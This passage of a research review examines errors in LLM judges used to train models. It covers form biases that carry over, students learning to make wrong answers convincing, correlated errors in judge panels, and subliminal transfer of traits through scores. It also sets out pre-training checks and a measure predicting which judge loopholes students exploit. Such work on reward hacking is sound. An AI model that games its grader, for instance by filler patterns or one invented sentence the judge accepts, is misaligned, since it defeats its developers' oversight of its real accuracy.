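A judge's errors about the form of an answer, such as its length, can carry over to any question. One grader accepted correct answers and 80% of wrong answers that had at least five words. Models trained on its grades wrote longer answers to new questions in all 8 runs. In earlier experiments, models trained with DPO also learned to prefer longer answers.

Yue and Vance compared different errors by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions:

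| What the grader did | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepted arbitrary wrong answers | 1% |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Accepted wrong answers, counting those that other judges also accept | 26% |
| Rejected right answers, as a strict judge does | 17–27% |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejected most right answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

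A learned form isn't always harmful. Training with the OLMo judge led Llama to answer one dataset's questions in full sentences, about twice as long as its earlier answers. Of the questions it had previously got wrong and still answered, it now got about a third right. But one smaller student trained without the drift penalty answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

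### When wrong answers become more convincing

Students can also learn to make wrong answers look right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without a key. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the model's answers to 1,319 new problems with known answers, up from 72% before training, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

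At the start, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. With accuracy at 21%, the pass rate was 0.21 × 0.96 + 0.79 × 0.65 = 0.72. Accuracy didn't improve, so the pass rate could rise only if the judge accepted more of the wrong answers. When Zhou rewarded answers for matching the answer key instead, the gap between pass rate and accuracy stayed the same, so DPO alone doesn't explain the rise.

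Zhou's student must have learned something more general about how to present an answer, because it can't reuse a memorized wrong number on a different problem. This fits Yue and Vance's result that form carries over, although Zhou's result seems to conflict with their finding that wrongly accepted answers have little effect on new questions. Zhou's student also had more room to vary its presentation, because it wrote a short explanation with each answer, while Yue and Vance's students wrote only a few words.

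Neither study tests this explanation directly. Zhou did not isolate what made the wrong answers convincing. It wasn't length, because the wrong answers the judge accepted became shorter on average. These answers were neatly structured but had faulty arithmetic.

The size of the effect depends on how often the student is wrong. Zhou kept accuracy low by suppressing the student's reasoning. When the student could reason at length, its accuracy was about 84% before training, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only 0.09. The result also varies between runs. With Gemma-3-12B as both student and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

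Zhou reduced the problem by changing what the judge does before it gives a verdict. A judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. In a related version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the student's answer and accepted only answers that matched its own. When used as the training reward, this version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method needs answers that can be matched exactly and a judge that can solve the problems. On programming tasks, the smallest judge became less reliable when it wrote its own solution first.

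### What a panel of judges removes

Developers often respond to a judge's mistakes by adding more judges. This removes mistakes that the judges don't share, so the benefit depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. By this formula, the ten are worth about 3.5. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1/0.39, or 2.6. The models were deciding whether one sentence follows from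 another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Accurate judges can still make correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on RewardBench, but Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between their errors. Adding weaker judges can make a panel's errors more independent without making its verdicts more accurate. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for these three, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three.

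A panel can easily outvote a single judge that accepts a wrong answer, but such errors carry over least to new questions. In Yue and Vance's study, the judges shared most of their false rejections. When one judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges, set to accept 35% of answers, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers. Llama students trained on its verdicts refused 95% of the former-state capitals they had known, and Qwen students 85%.

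The panel separated right from wrong answers better than its members did, so a developer could set a looser cutoff without accepting more wrong answers than a single judge would. By Yue and Vance's count, a panel with that cutoff would reject only two to four of the twelve, but they didn't train students with it.

Wrong answers that look plausible are a harder problem for panels. Suppose each of three judges accepts 90% of plausible wrong answers and 10% of implausible ones, and half of the wrong answers are plausible. Each judge then accepts 50% of all wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would accept 12.5%. Instead, all three accept 36.5% (½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³). If training makes every wrong answer plausible, all three accept 73%.

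Zhou proves more generally that if every judge is more likely to accept answers that look more plausible, making wrong answers look more plausible can't lower the panel's acceptance rate. This holds for any voting rule in which an extra "yes" never counts against an answer. The proof doesn't cover judges that work out the answer independently.

In Zhou's experiment, a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted an answer only if all three did. After self-play, the panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs. Training against the panel's verdict raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%, and a larger Qwen judge outside the panel accepted 85% of them instead of 56%. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure with several evaluators. Their combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's,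 but late in training it kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell.

The best evidence for panels of judges comes from *Judging the Judges*, the October 2026 study of rubric rewards (a position-bias study has the same title). The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions using ratings from two judges. Training on the average of the two ratings gave a HealthBench score of 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training on each judge alone. The score rose to 0.347 when the researchers then set the advantage to zero for the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most.

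With another pair of judges, filtering plus weighting each judge by its confidence scored 0.364, against 0.339 for the best single judge. The gain on science questions was not statistically significant. The filter is also sensitive to its cut-off. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the chosen cut-off scored 0.330, while slightly stricter and looser ones scored 0.301 and 0.273, both below the 0.314 scored without a filter.

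According to the study, filtering by disagreement can't remove biases that both judges share, and it may discard an answer where only one judge noticed a safety problem. The disagreements it removes may sometimes reflect how strict each judge is more than mistakes. In additional runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek judge, GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of the discarded answers.

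There is less evidence on how shared errors affect students trained with DPO. Hossain and colleagues deliberately corrupted preference labels and kept the pairs on which the judges agreed. Once corruption reached 20%, the students separated good answers from bad ones by smaller margins on new pairs. Any change in how often they preferred the right answer was too small to distinguish from chance. The students had only 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters.

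### Longer answers and raw ratings

Yue and Vance's main students had 7 or 8 billion parameters and wrote answers of a few words. In three smaller students, errors about single answers were again mostly limited to the training questions, and the judges' rejections carried over more weakly. The researchers also looked for a similar effect in harmless and harmful open-ended requests. The judges' rejections of harmless answers were not concentrated in particular categories, so the researchers had no pattern to test and trained no students. It is therefore unknown whether a judge can make a student give up a whole category of longer tasks.

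The judges' probabilities also became accept-or-reject verdicts before training, so the results don't directly show what raw ratings would do. If the reward had been the raw probability, "Rome" would have earned 0.96 and "I don't know" 0.5, so training would have favored answering. The student would probably have behaved more like those trained at the 0.5 threshold, which kept at least 88% of the former-state capitals but mostly abstained too rarely.

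If a judge rates every answer about former states one point too low, the error has no effect in ordinary GRPO without an "I don't know" option, because the shift cancels within each group. When "I don't know" gets the fixed reward of 0.5, the shift no longer cancels, because it lowers only the rewards for the other answers. The shift also affects a filter that keeps only answers rated 8 or higher, which could remove most examples about former states from the training data even if the judge ranks the answers to each question correctly.

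## Can scores pass on traits unrelated to the answers being scored?

The category doubts in the previous section came from verdicts on the student's answers about capitals. A judge can also have leanings unrelated to the answers it scores, such as a fondness for sloths. In *subliminal learning*, a trait passes from one model to another through data that never mentions it. For example, a model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

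Transfer through text is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. Transfer was usually strongest at a middling matrix size (the "rank") and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also tended to disappear when the system prompt differed between training and testing. A LessWrong post, *subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right ...*, instead reports that transfer grew with rank for DPO on selected preference pairs. Results from one training method may therefore not hold for another.

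In two studies from 2026, the student learned only from its own outputs, and the judge could influence it only by scoring them.

### Ranking a student's number sequences

In March 2026, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, used two copies of Qwen2.5-7B as student and judge. The student had no special instructions and wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge's system prompt told it that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time. The judge wrote nothing. The score of a continuation $c$ was the difference between two log-likelihoods:

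$$\Delta s(c)=\log p(c\mid\text{animal prompt})-\log p(c\mid\text{neutral prompt})$$

A continuation with a log-likelihood of −40.0 under the animal prompt and −40.3 under the neutral one would score 0.3. For each sequence, the highest-scoring continuation became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected answer.

The researchers trained one student on these pairs with DPO, and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. A control student learned from pairs ranked by the neutral prompt alone. They then measured how likely each student was to pick the animal in multiple-choice questions with five options. These are the shifts, apparently in percentage points:

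| Animal | Normal labels, compared with control | Swapped labels, compared with control | Gap between normal and swapped | Same gap after a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

The gap between students trained on normal and swapped labels is the best evidence that scores can pass on unrelated traits, because both students saw the same texts. For cats and lions, the labels clearly passed on the preference. The effects may be larger than they would be for other animals, since the researchers chose animals for which the judge already had a measurable preference.

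In the second round, the trained students wrote new sequences and the judge ranked them. The effect grew only when Magistrali and colleagues fine-tuned students on the chosen sequences without DPO. For lions, for example, the gap grew from 2.26 to 3.72. With DPO, the gap shrank for all three animals, although the researchers describe the effect as growing over rounds.

### One judge's full score in GRPO

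An ordinary judge gives a score without subtracting a neutral judge's score. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Kim and Choi tested whether a trait can still pass to the trained model when judges score this way. They estimate that subtracting a neutral judge's scores would have removed 96% to 99.6% of their judges' effect, leaving mostly the part tied to the animal.

The students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers such as 4.27. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model that had been given a favourite animal through a system prompt or fine-tuning. The reward was the log-likelihood the judge assigned to the whole list. Training used standard GRPO with groups of eight lists and 80 updates. Lists that contained either animal's name, or broke the format in other ways, got the lowest reward in their group.

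Training on lists can shift a student's animal preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's animal. Kim and Choi therefore paired each run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge with a different favourite. For sloths and lemurs, let $B$ be the average of $\log p(\text{sloth})-\log p(\text{lemur})$ over 40 unfinished statements about a favourite animal. Transfer is half the difference between the two runs' changes in $B$:

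$$S=\tfrac12\left(\Delta B_{\text{sloth judge}}-\Delta B_{\text{lemur judge}}\right)$$

In one set of eight paired Llama runs on number lists, $B$ fell by an average of 0.59 with the sloth-loving judge and 0.77 with the lemur-loving judge, so $S$ was 0.09. Without the lemur-loving judge's runs for comparison, the sloth-loving judge would have seemed to teach the student to prefer lemurs.

Two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals gave 48 combinations. Kim and Choi dropped two because the untrained student broke the format too often. They found transfer in 17 at a false-discovery rate of 5%, meaning about one in twenty such findings would be a false alarm. An eighteenth narrowly missed that level. Six of the 17 used number lists, which can't contain letters. In one of the others, the student wrote words early on such as "squishy" and "goo", which the slug-loving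 judge favoured. The other 16 remained significant when that combination was excluded.

The effect was small. Over the 18 combinations, $S$ averaged 0.035, which changes the ratio between the two names' likelihoods by a factor of $e^{2\times0.035}\approx1.07$. If one student gave both names 50%, its partner would give the favoured name about 52%. Chance alone often made individual pairs of runs differ by more than this, so each result is an average over many pairs, with at least 16 for every combination that showed transfer.

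### Four stages between the judge and the answer

Kim and Choi explain the mixed results with four stages, any of which can fail:

1. *Emission*: the judge's favourite animal affects how it scores the lists.
2. *Absorption*: the lists it favours are ones that pull the student toward that animal.
3. *Transfer*: those pulls add up over training instead of cancelling.
4. *Behaviour*: the shift reaches the words the student uses when it answers.

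The animal named in a judge's prompt affected its scores in 45 of the 46 combinations. In those, scores for the same lists differed more between judges with different animals than between judges with the same animal. For invented words, each judge gave higher scores to strings that shared letters with its animal's name. For numbers, judges favoured larger or smaller values depending on their animal, but the direction was unrelated to the animal's real size.

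These leanings depended more on which animal the judge's prompt named than on the attitude it expressed. Changing "You love" to "You hate" left most of the number preferences in place. Kim and Choi also trained students with reworded prompts in six combinations. Students shifted toward the animal in five combinations with "love", three with "hate" and two with "You have read about".

Absorption depends on the student. Suppose a small change to the student's weights makes it like sloths slightly more. Some number lists then become more likely and others less likely, because the same weights produce both. Let $k(c)$ be that change for list $c$, and let $d(c)$ be half the difference between the advantages that the two judges would give it. After one update, to a first approximation,

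$$\Delta S\approx\eta\sum_c d(c)\,k(c)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the sloth judge favours lists with a positive $k$, rewarding them also moves the student toward sloths. If it favours lists with a negative $k$, the student moves away from them.

Traits that are visible in the answers can shift in a similar way, as in the earlier example of length and confidence. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, rewarded a small Qwen model only for correct arithmetic but put a suggested answer in each prompt. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Following the suggestion went along with being right during training, so the shift didn't require a judge with a hidden preference.

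Absorption measured before training only roughly predicts transfer. Across 35 combinations, the correlation between the two was 0.49. The combination with the highest absorption showed almost no transfer. A rule based on absorption predicted which combinations would show transfer with 57% accuracy, less than the 61% from always predicting "no". One reason is that $k$ and the student's lists both change during training, which can weaken or reverse the pull.

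The shift often did not reach the students' choice of animal. Kim and Choi sampled answers from students in 12 combinations, and the choice moved in two. Half the gap between the paired students was 0.5 percentage points in one and 0.9 in the other, and neither result remained significant after correction for 12 tests. The form of the animal's name seems to matter. For warblers and slugs, the shift reached the capitalized singular that students use in a direct answer. The transfer was twice as large for sloths and lemurs, but it did not reach that form, and the students' choices stayed the same.

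### Removing the difference between the judges

To check which part of the reward mattered, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list during training. They split the scores into the average $c$ and half the difference $s$, then trained on

$$r=c+\alpha s$$

Each run gets its own judge's score when $\alpha=1$, and both runs get the same reward when $\alpha=0$. In the two combinations tested, setting $\alpha$ to 0 lowered $S$ from 0.073 to −0.034 and from 0.089 to 0.004, and neither of the lower values differed significantly from zero. The students moved about as far from their starting point as before.

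This result was expected, since two runs with identical rewards can differ only by chance, but it does rule out a flaw in the pairing as the source of the effect. When the difference was doubled, $S$ rose in one combination and fell in the other, and neither change was statistically significant. A matching increase in transfer would have been stronger evidence.

Replacing the eight scores in each group with evenly spaced ranks barely changed transfer in either combination. How the lists ranked was enough to pass on the trait, so correcting the spacing of a judge's scores would not block it.

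### Judges built on other models

When the judge came from the other model family, its animal still affected its scores in 45 of 46 combinations, but no combination showed significant transfer. Judges with 8 billion parameters, from either family, also produced no significant transfer in 16 tests. These judges favoured different lists from the student's own judge, and the correlation between their animal-related preferences and its own was at most 0.12.

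Judges from the other family could still have had a small effect that went undetected. Averaged over all combinations, $S$ was 0.002 with these judges (95% interval −0.001 to 0.005), compared with 0.016 when the judge was the student's own model. The top of that interval is about a third of the same-model effect. The risk therefore seems greatest when a model judges copies of itself, as in some of the self-training experiments described earlier.

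Preference data from other sources can, however, carry traits between different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes selecting preference pairs from a public collection, favouring those where a system prompt most increased a model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. DPO on the selected pairs made several different student models more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the prompt. The students had not written the answers, which were ordinary text and so could carry far more information than a list of numbers.

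### Judges that like rude or harsh answers

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges told to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, paired with judges told to love being polite, gentle or neutral. The students again wrote only invented words or numbers. At the end of training, 6 of 12 combinations showed a significant shift, four toward the judge's trait and two away from it.

In three combinations, all with Qwen, the shift also appeared in the choices implied by the student's answer probabilities, by at most one percentage point. Kim and Choi call this a safety risk in standard GRPO. But their questions were about the student's own manner, such as its reply style, and they did not test whether it became ruder to users.

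### Would written ratings do the same?

Both studies' main experiments score text by its likelihood, which differs at least slightly for almost any two lists. A judge that writes a rating from 1 to 10 would give many lists the same number, but a small bias could still affect its ratings. If the judge might give either a 7 or an 8, and its preference for an animal raises the expected score by 0.02, a sampled rating will be an 8 two percentage points more often. That difference could accumulate over many answers, although the noise in the ratings would be far larger than the bias.

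It is also unclear whether a judge asked about quality would have the leaning. A text can be likely under a prompt about sloths without the judge rating it higher. Neither study tested written ratings, so applying their results to such ratings is an inference.

The closest test is a side experiment by Magistrali and colleagues, in which the judge chose between two number sequences according to its "inner preferences". They read its choice from the probabilities of the two labels, averaged over both orders. They then trained one student on the normal labels and another on swapped labels, and counted the questions on which the first favoured the judge's preferred animal more than the second did. When only the system prompt biased the judge, this share was 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Successful transfer would have put these figures well above 50%. When training had also biased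 the judge, they were 2%, 84% and 62%. The labels evidently changed the students, but not reliably in the direction of the judge's preference.

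## What can be checked in the judge and its scores before training?

UltraFeedback, the collection of GPT-4 ratings used in many of the experiments above, once contained a serious error that someone found by sorting a column. To build the collection, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024, *ULTRAFEEDBACK*) had 17 models write 255,864 answers to 63,967 prompts, about four per prompt. They gave GPT-4 all the answers to a prompt together, and it rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Separately, they gave it each answer alone, and it wrote a critique and an overall score.

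The developers of the chatbot Zephyr-7B-beta used the overall scores to choose pairs for DPO. In late 2023, Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted these pairs by the chosen answer's score, highest first, and found that some of the top answers were poor. GPT-4's critiques of these answers were highly negative, but the score was usually 10, the maximum. Argilla reported the bug and narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples. Since GPT-4 had described the faults, the high scores are more likely to have come from an error in producing or recording the number than from a tendency to rate bad answers highly.

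Even if every faulty example came from a different prompt, the error would affect only about 3% of prompts. But Argilla's correction replaced the overall score with the average of the four aspect ratings, which changed the chosen answer in about half of the cases. Argilla used this data and Zephyr's training recipe to train Notus, a 7-billion-parameter model that beat Zephyr-7B-beta and Claude 2 on AlpacaEval. Most of the changed labels were unrelated to the false 10s, so the result doesn't show what effect removing the false 10s had. Argilla left open whether the average or the overall score would work better once the overall scores were repaired.

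Cui and colleagues found some evidence that aspect ratings train a better reward model than overall scores do. A reward model trained with aspect ratings matched human choices on 65.2% of pairs in WebGPT, a set of long answers to questions, compared with 62.0% for one trained with overall scores. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the two were equal at 71.0%. They suggest that separate aspects are easier to rate precisely, and that seeing four answers together makes GPT-4's ratings more consistent. The false 10s could also help explain the difference, if they were still in the data.

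Correctly recorded labels can also favour one value over another. UltraFeedback's four aspects don't include safety. In 2026, *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 random pairs with three other scorers. Two general reward models scored the chosen answer higher in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a scorer trained for safety did so in only 45.2%, slightly below chance. The paper concludes that the labels encode a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Random pairs probably include many harmless questions, so the 45.2% doesn't show how often the labels favour the less safe answer when the two values conflict.

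A developer can run several checks before training, listed here from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | What it costs | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram, and ties within prompts | Nothing extra | Compression, favoured values, ties | Preferences for length, position or style |
| Repeat ratings | More runs of the judge | Noise | Any error the judge repeats |
| Edits to one feature | New versions of texts or prompts, and more runs | Effects of order, length, format or scale wording | Features nobody edits |
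| Known good and bad answers | Trusted labels, and more runs | Failure to tell good from bad | Errors among answers of similar quality |

### Using the scores already collected

A histogram of all the ratings can look well spread even when the ratings provide no training signal. Suppose a judge gives every answer to one prompt a 6, every answer to a second a 7, every answer to a third an 8, and every answer to a fourth a 9. The histogram is flat across four values, but the answers to each prompt all tie, so GRPO learns nothing. The developer therefore also has to count ties within each prompt.

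When a judge gives both criterion ratings and an overall score, the two should be consistent. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) measures how much of the variation in overall verdicts the criterion ratings explain. With DeepSeek-R1-32B as the judge on Arena-Hard Auto, a set of difficult user prompts, more than 90% of the variation was unexplained. The study also found correlations above 0.93 between criteria, which suggests that some judges barely distinguish them. Comparing overall scores with aspect ratings could also have flagged UltraFeedback's false 10s wherever the aspect ratings were low. This check can't show which of two conflicting scores is wrong, and it won't catch a judge that rates an answer too highly on everything.

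### Rating the same texts again

Repeat ratings show how noisy the scores are, and that noise limits how small a difference any later check can detect. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calculated that limit for comparisons between systems. With thirty test items, one judge and one run, the smallest detectable difference was between 0.58 and 1.24 points on a 0–5 scale, depending on the benchmark. Adding items helps only up to a point, because it doesn't average out a single judge's biases. On three of four benchmarks, two judges with thirty items were more reliable than one judge with any number of items.

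Comparing ratings of the same texts takes fewer texts than comparing ratings of different ones, because differences between the texts cancel. This makes it practical to check whether a provider's model update has changed a judge. Sunkavalli detected four of five changes in severity between versions by having both versions score the same 20 essays. Detecting the smallest change would have taken about 100 essays. A check on average severity can still miss an update that raises some scores and lowers others by the same amount.

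Repeats can't expose a steady preference, such as an extra point for bullet points.

### Changing one feature at a time

A developer can find such preferences by holding quality fixed and varying one thing, as in the swap, length and markdown tests described earlier. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) uses the same three kinds of test. The scale-reversal test of Kim and colleagues is another example, and it accounts for disagreement between identical runs.

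*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) makes a similar correction for chance across twelve tests of bias. Among five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5, the median judge changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would produce. The figure was 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so by this measure the newer judges were no steadier than GPT-4o.

Statistical significance is a poor guide to which of these effects matter. When a judge nearly always repeats its verdicts, even a handful of changes is significant, so almost every test would show a bias by that standard. The study therefore also requires a minimum effect size. The median 2026 judge is biased in six of the twelve tests if the minimum is 2 changed verdicts per 100, and in three if it is 10 per 100. How large an effect must be to matter for training also depends on the feature, since a student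 model can learn to write longer answers but can't choose which slot they appear in.

A judge can pass an edit test because its scale is too coarse to show a shift. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that a judge may detect a changed claim and still return the same verdict. The judge's probabilities can reveal some of these shifts. A pass also covers only the edits tried, and testing more edits may find more failures.

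Judges can share biases that no obvious edit would reveal. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of how models behaved matched the models' descriptions of themselves, while human ratings of the same samples did not. Length, markdown and signs of enthusiasm didn't explain the match. Comparing the judges with one another would not have exposed the bias, because they shared it. The study also found a bias that an edit could catch. Judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

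### Formal bounds on the effect of an edit

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, turn edit tests into a guarantee. Let $D$ be a batch of answers and $D'$ the same batch after a random edit to one answer, such as reformatting it. If $M(D)$ is the list of final scores, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[\lVert M(D)-M(D')\rVert>\tau\big]\le\delta$$

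In words, an edit moves the scores by more than $\tau$ with a probability of at most $\delta$. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score the batch.
2. Edit and re-score it many times, and compute the root-mean-square change, $\Delta$.
3. If $\Delta\sqrt{2/\delta}$ is not below $\tau$, shrink all scores toward a central value until it is.
4. Add random noise, up to a limit that the method calculates.

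Suppose reformatting changes the scores by 0.3 points in this sense, and the developer wants $\tau=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$. Then $0.3\times\sqrt{200}$ is 4.2, so the scores must shrink to less than 12% of their original spread. Feuer and colleagues used these values of $\tau$ and $\delta$ for four judges on Arena-Hard Auto and kept correlations of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

The guarantee has limited use for training, because preference pairs and standardized GRPO both cancel the effect of shrinking all scores evenly. The theorem also holds with almost no noise, so the noise doesn't limit the bias. If a judge scores markdown higher before the procedure, a student trained on the order of the bounded scores can still learn that preference.

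Feuer and colleagues also stress that the guarantee applies only to the batch they tested and the edits they chose, plus any unknown biases whose effects are no larger than those of the edits. In reinforcement learning, the student writes a new batch at every step, so a guarantee for one batch does not extend to the next.

### Known good and bad answers

Edit tests show what a judge reacts to, but not whether it can recognize a good answer. For that, a developer again needs anchors, this time answers known to be right or wrong. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, took 500 questions from each of three benchmarks and had four open judges rate the correct answer and a wrong one from 1 to 5. The judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, did this with and without seeing the benchmark's correct answer:

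| What the judge saw | Average for correct answers | Average for wrong answers | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 3.91 | 2.32 | 1.59 |
| Correct answer as well | 4.90 | 1.60 | 3.30 |

When the judges weren't given the correct answer, they rated known-correct answers 4 or 5 only 73.3% of the time. Guerra and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the judges' ratings, and its usual diagnostics looked good. Those diagnostics test whether the calculation has settled on a stable result, which can happen even if the ratings measure quality badly.

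The check should use the same prompt as training. A separation of 3.30 measured with reference answers is weak evidence about a judge that will work without them. It may also overstate how well a judge with reference answers will separate correct from wrong answers during training. The correct anchors were the reference answers themselves, so the judge only had to notice a match. The wrong anchors came from the benchmarks' lists of wrong options, and a student's own mistakes may be more convincing.

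Good and bad anchors catch different failures, because a judge that rejects everything will still catch every bad answer. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes this trade-off in 21 judges that monitor an AI product for schools. At first, only 0.6% of the judges' alarms were correct. The team raised this to 49% by softening the rubrics, choosing a judge model for each task and requiring several runs to agree before raising an alarm. Tests on a separate set of egregious failures confirmed that all 21 judges still caught the worst cases, but such tests can't show whether the judges had started to miss subtler ones.

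Anchors can be faulty too. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), a model wrote false answers in Turkish and English to test judges, but a setting cut some of them off after a few words. The truncated answers produced a statistically robust 32-point difference between the languages. Reading a sample of the anchors would probably have revealed the problem.

Human scores for a small sample are the most informative anchors, and developers can also use them for calibration. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) recommend a new audit for each model or setting because uncalibrated scores can reverse a ranking. In Sunkavalli's essay data, calibration reduced the highest share of essays wrongly failed by any judge from 56% to 10%, but the judges still disagreed about individual essays.

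### When the end of the scale looks like bias

Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 5 and adds one point for bold text, whatever the answer's quality. Bold text then raises a 3 to a 4, but a 5 stays at 5 because the scale stops there. A developer could wrongly conclude that the judge rewards bold text only in weaker answers.

Noise in scores near the top of the scale can also look like a penalty for an edit. For example, a judge might give some answers the top score of 5 in 80% of readings and a 4 in the rest. If the developer selects those that got a 5 on the first reading and then edits them, the second reading will average 4.8 even if the edit has no effect, because a 5 can only stay the same or fall. Rating the unedited answers again would show the same drop, which is another reason to compare edited answers with repeat ratings of the originals.

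A judge can create such a limit by avoiding one end of its scale. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures whether chatbots encourage users to form one-sided attachments, by comparing scores in test conversations with scores in control conversations. One judge gave the controls an average of 0.289. The other rarely gave a 0 and averaged 1.207, which left less room for the test conversations to score higher. With the second judge, the number of significant results in one group of 24 tests fell from 22 to 12, and the overall effects for two Claude models became negative. The two judges still ranked the chatbots in almost the same order.

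A simple safeguard is to repeat the analysis without texts near the end of the scale. Kapetanovic and colleagues did this after finding that an old score in the prompt lowered new ratings. The drops were larger near the top, as expected with a ceiling. But without the texts near the top, ratings still fell in 50 of 60 combinations of judge and task, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23 points, so the ceiling can't explain the whole effect.

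Other safeguards change the statistical model. *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (Lee and Lee, 2025) reviews the problems with comparing changes between groups when outcomes are limited, and recommends models designed for such outcomes. When testing whether judges favour their own answers, *Play Favorites* (2025) replaced an ordinary regression with one for ordered levels, and the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured themselves. A Tobit model instead treats a 5 as "5 or more". In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a survey experiment with people, using a Tobit model raised one estimated effect from 0.53 to 0.59 standard deviations.

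Like calibration, these models can't separate texts that all received the top rating. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated an exam so easy that a quarter of the candidates answered everything correctly, and switching to a bounded scale did not separate any more of the top candidates. It is better to test a judge on texts whose initial scores are near the middle of the scale.

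### Which flaw will the student find?

These checks can leave a developer with a long list of flaws and no indication of which ones training will amplify. In November 2026, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a way to predict this. A flaw can affect GRPO only if the student writes an answer that exploits it and the judge then rewards that answer. Their *exposure* score multiplies the two rates:

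$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat p$ is how often the untrained student writes a given pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts that pattern as a correct answer. Their product, the exposure, is the expected number of answers with that pattern that are wrongly rewarded per step. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that the student writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 63% of the time has an exposure of 6.5. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the student writes only 0.3% of the time has an exposure of 0.7.

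Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a judge that compared each answer with the correct one and accepted or rejected it. They tracked 14 patterns that contain no solution, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before this training, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers matched any of these patterns, too few for training to amplify. The researchers therefore added the patterns to the model's fine-tuning data at different rates before reinforcement learning began. For each pattern, they measured the share of test answers that used it and were wrong but accepted by the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited when this share rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

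Students exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The middle column below gives the number of those 12 runs in which each measure put the first exploited pattern at the top. The last column, from the 24 runs with the four main judges, gives the probability that an exploited pattern scores higher than an unexploited one, where 0.5 is chance:

| Predictor | First exploited pattern ranked top | Separation of exploited from unexploited patterns |
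|---|---|---|
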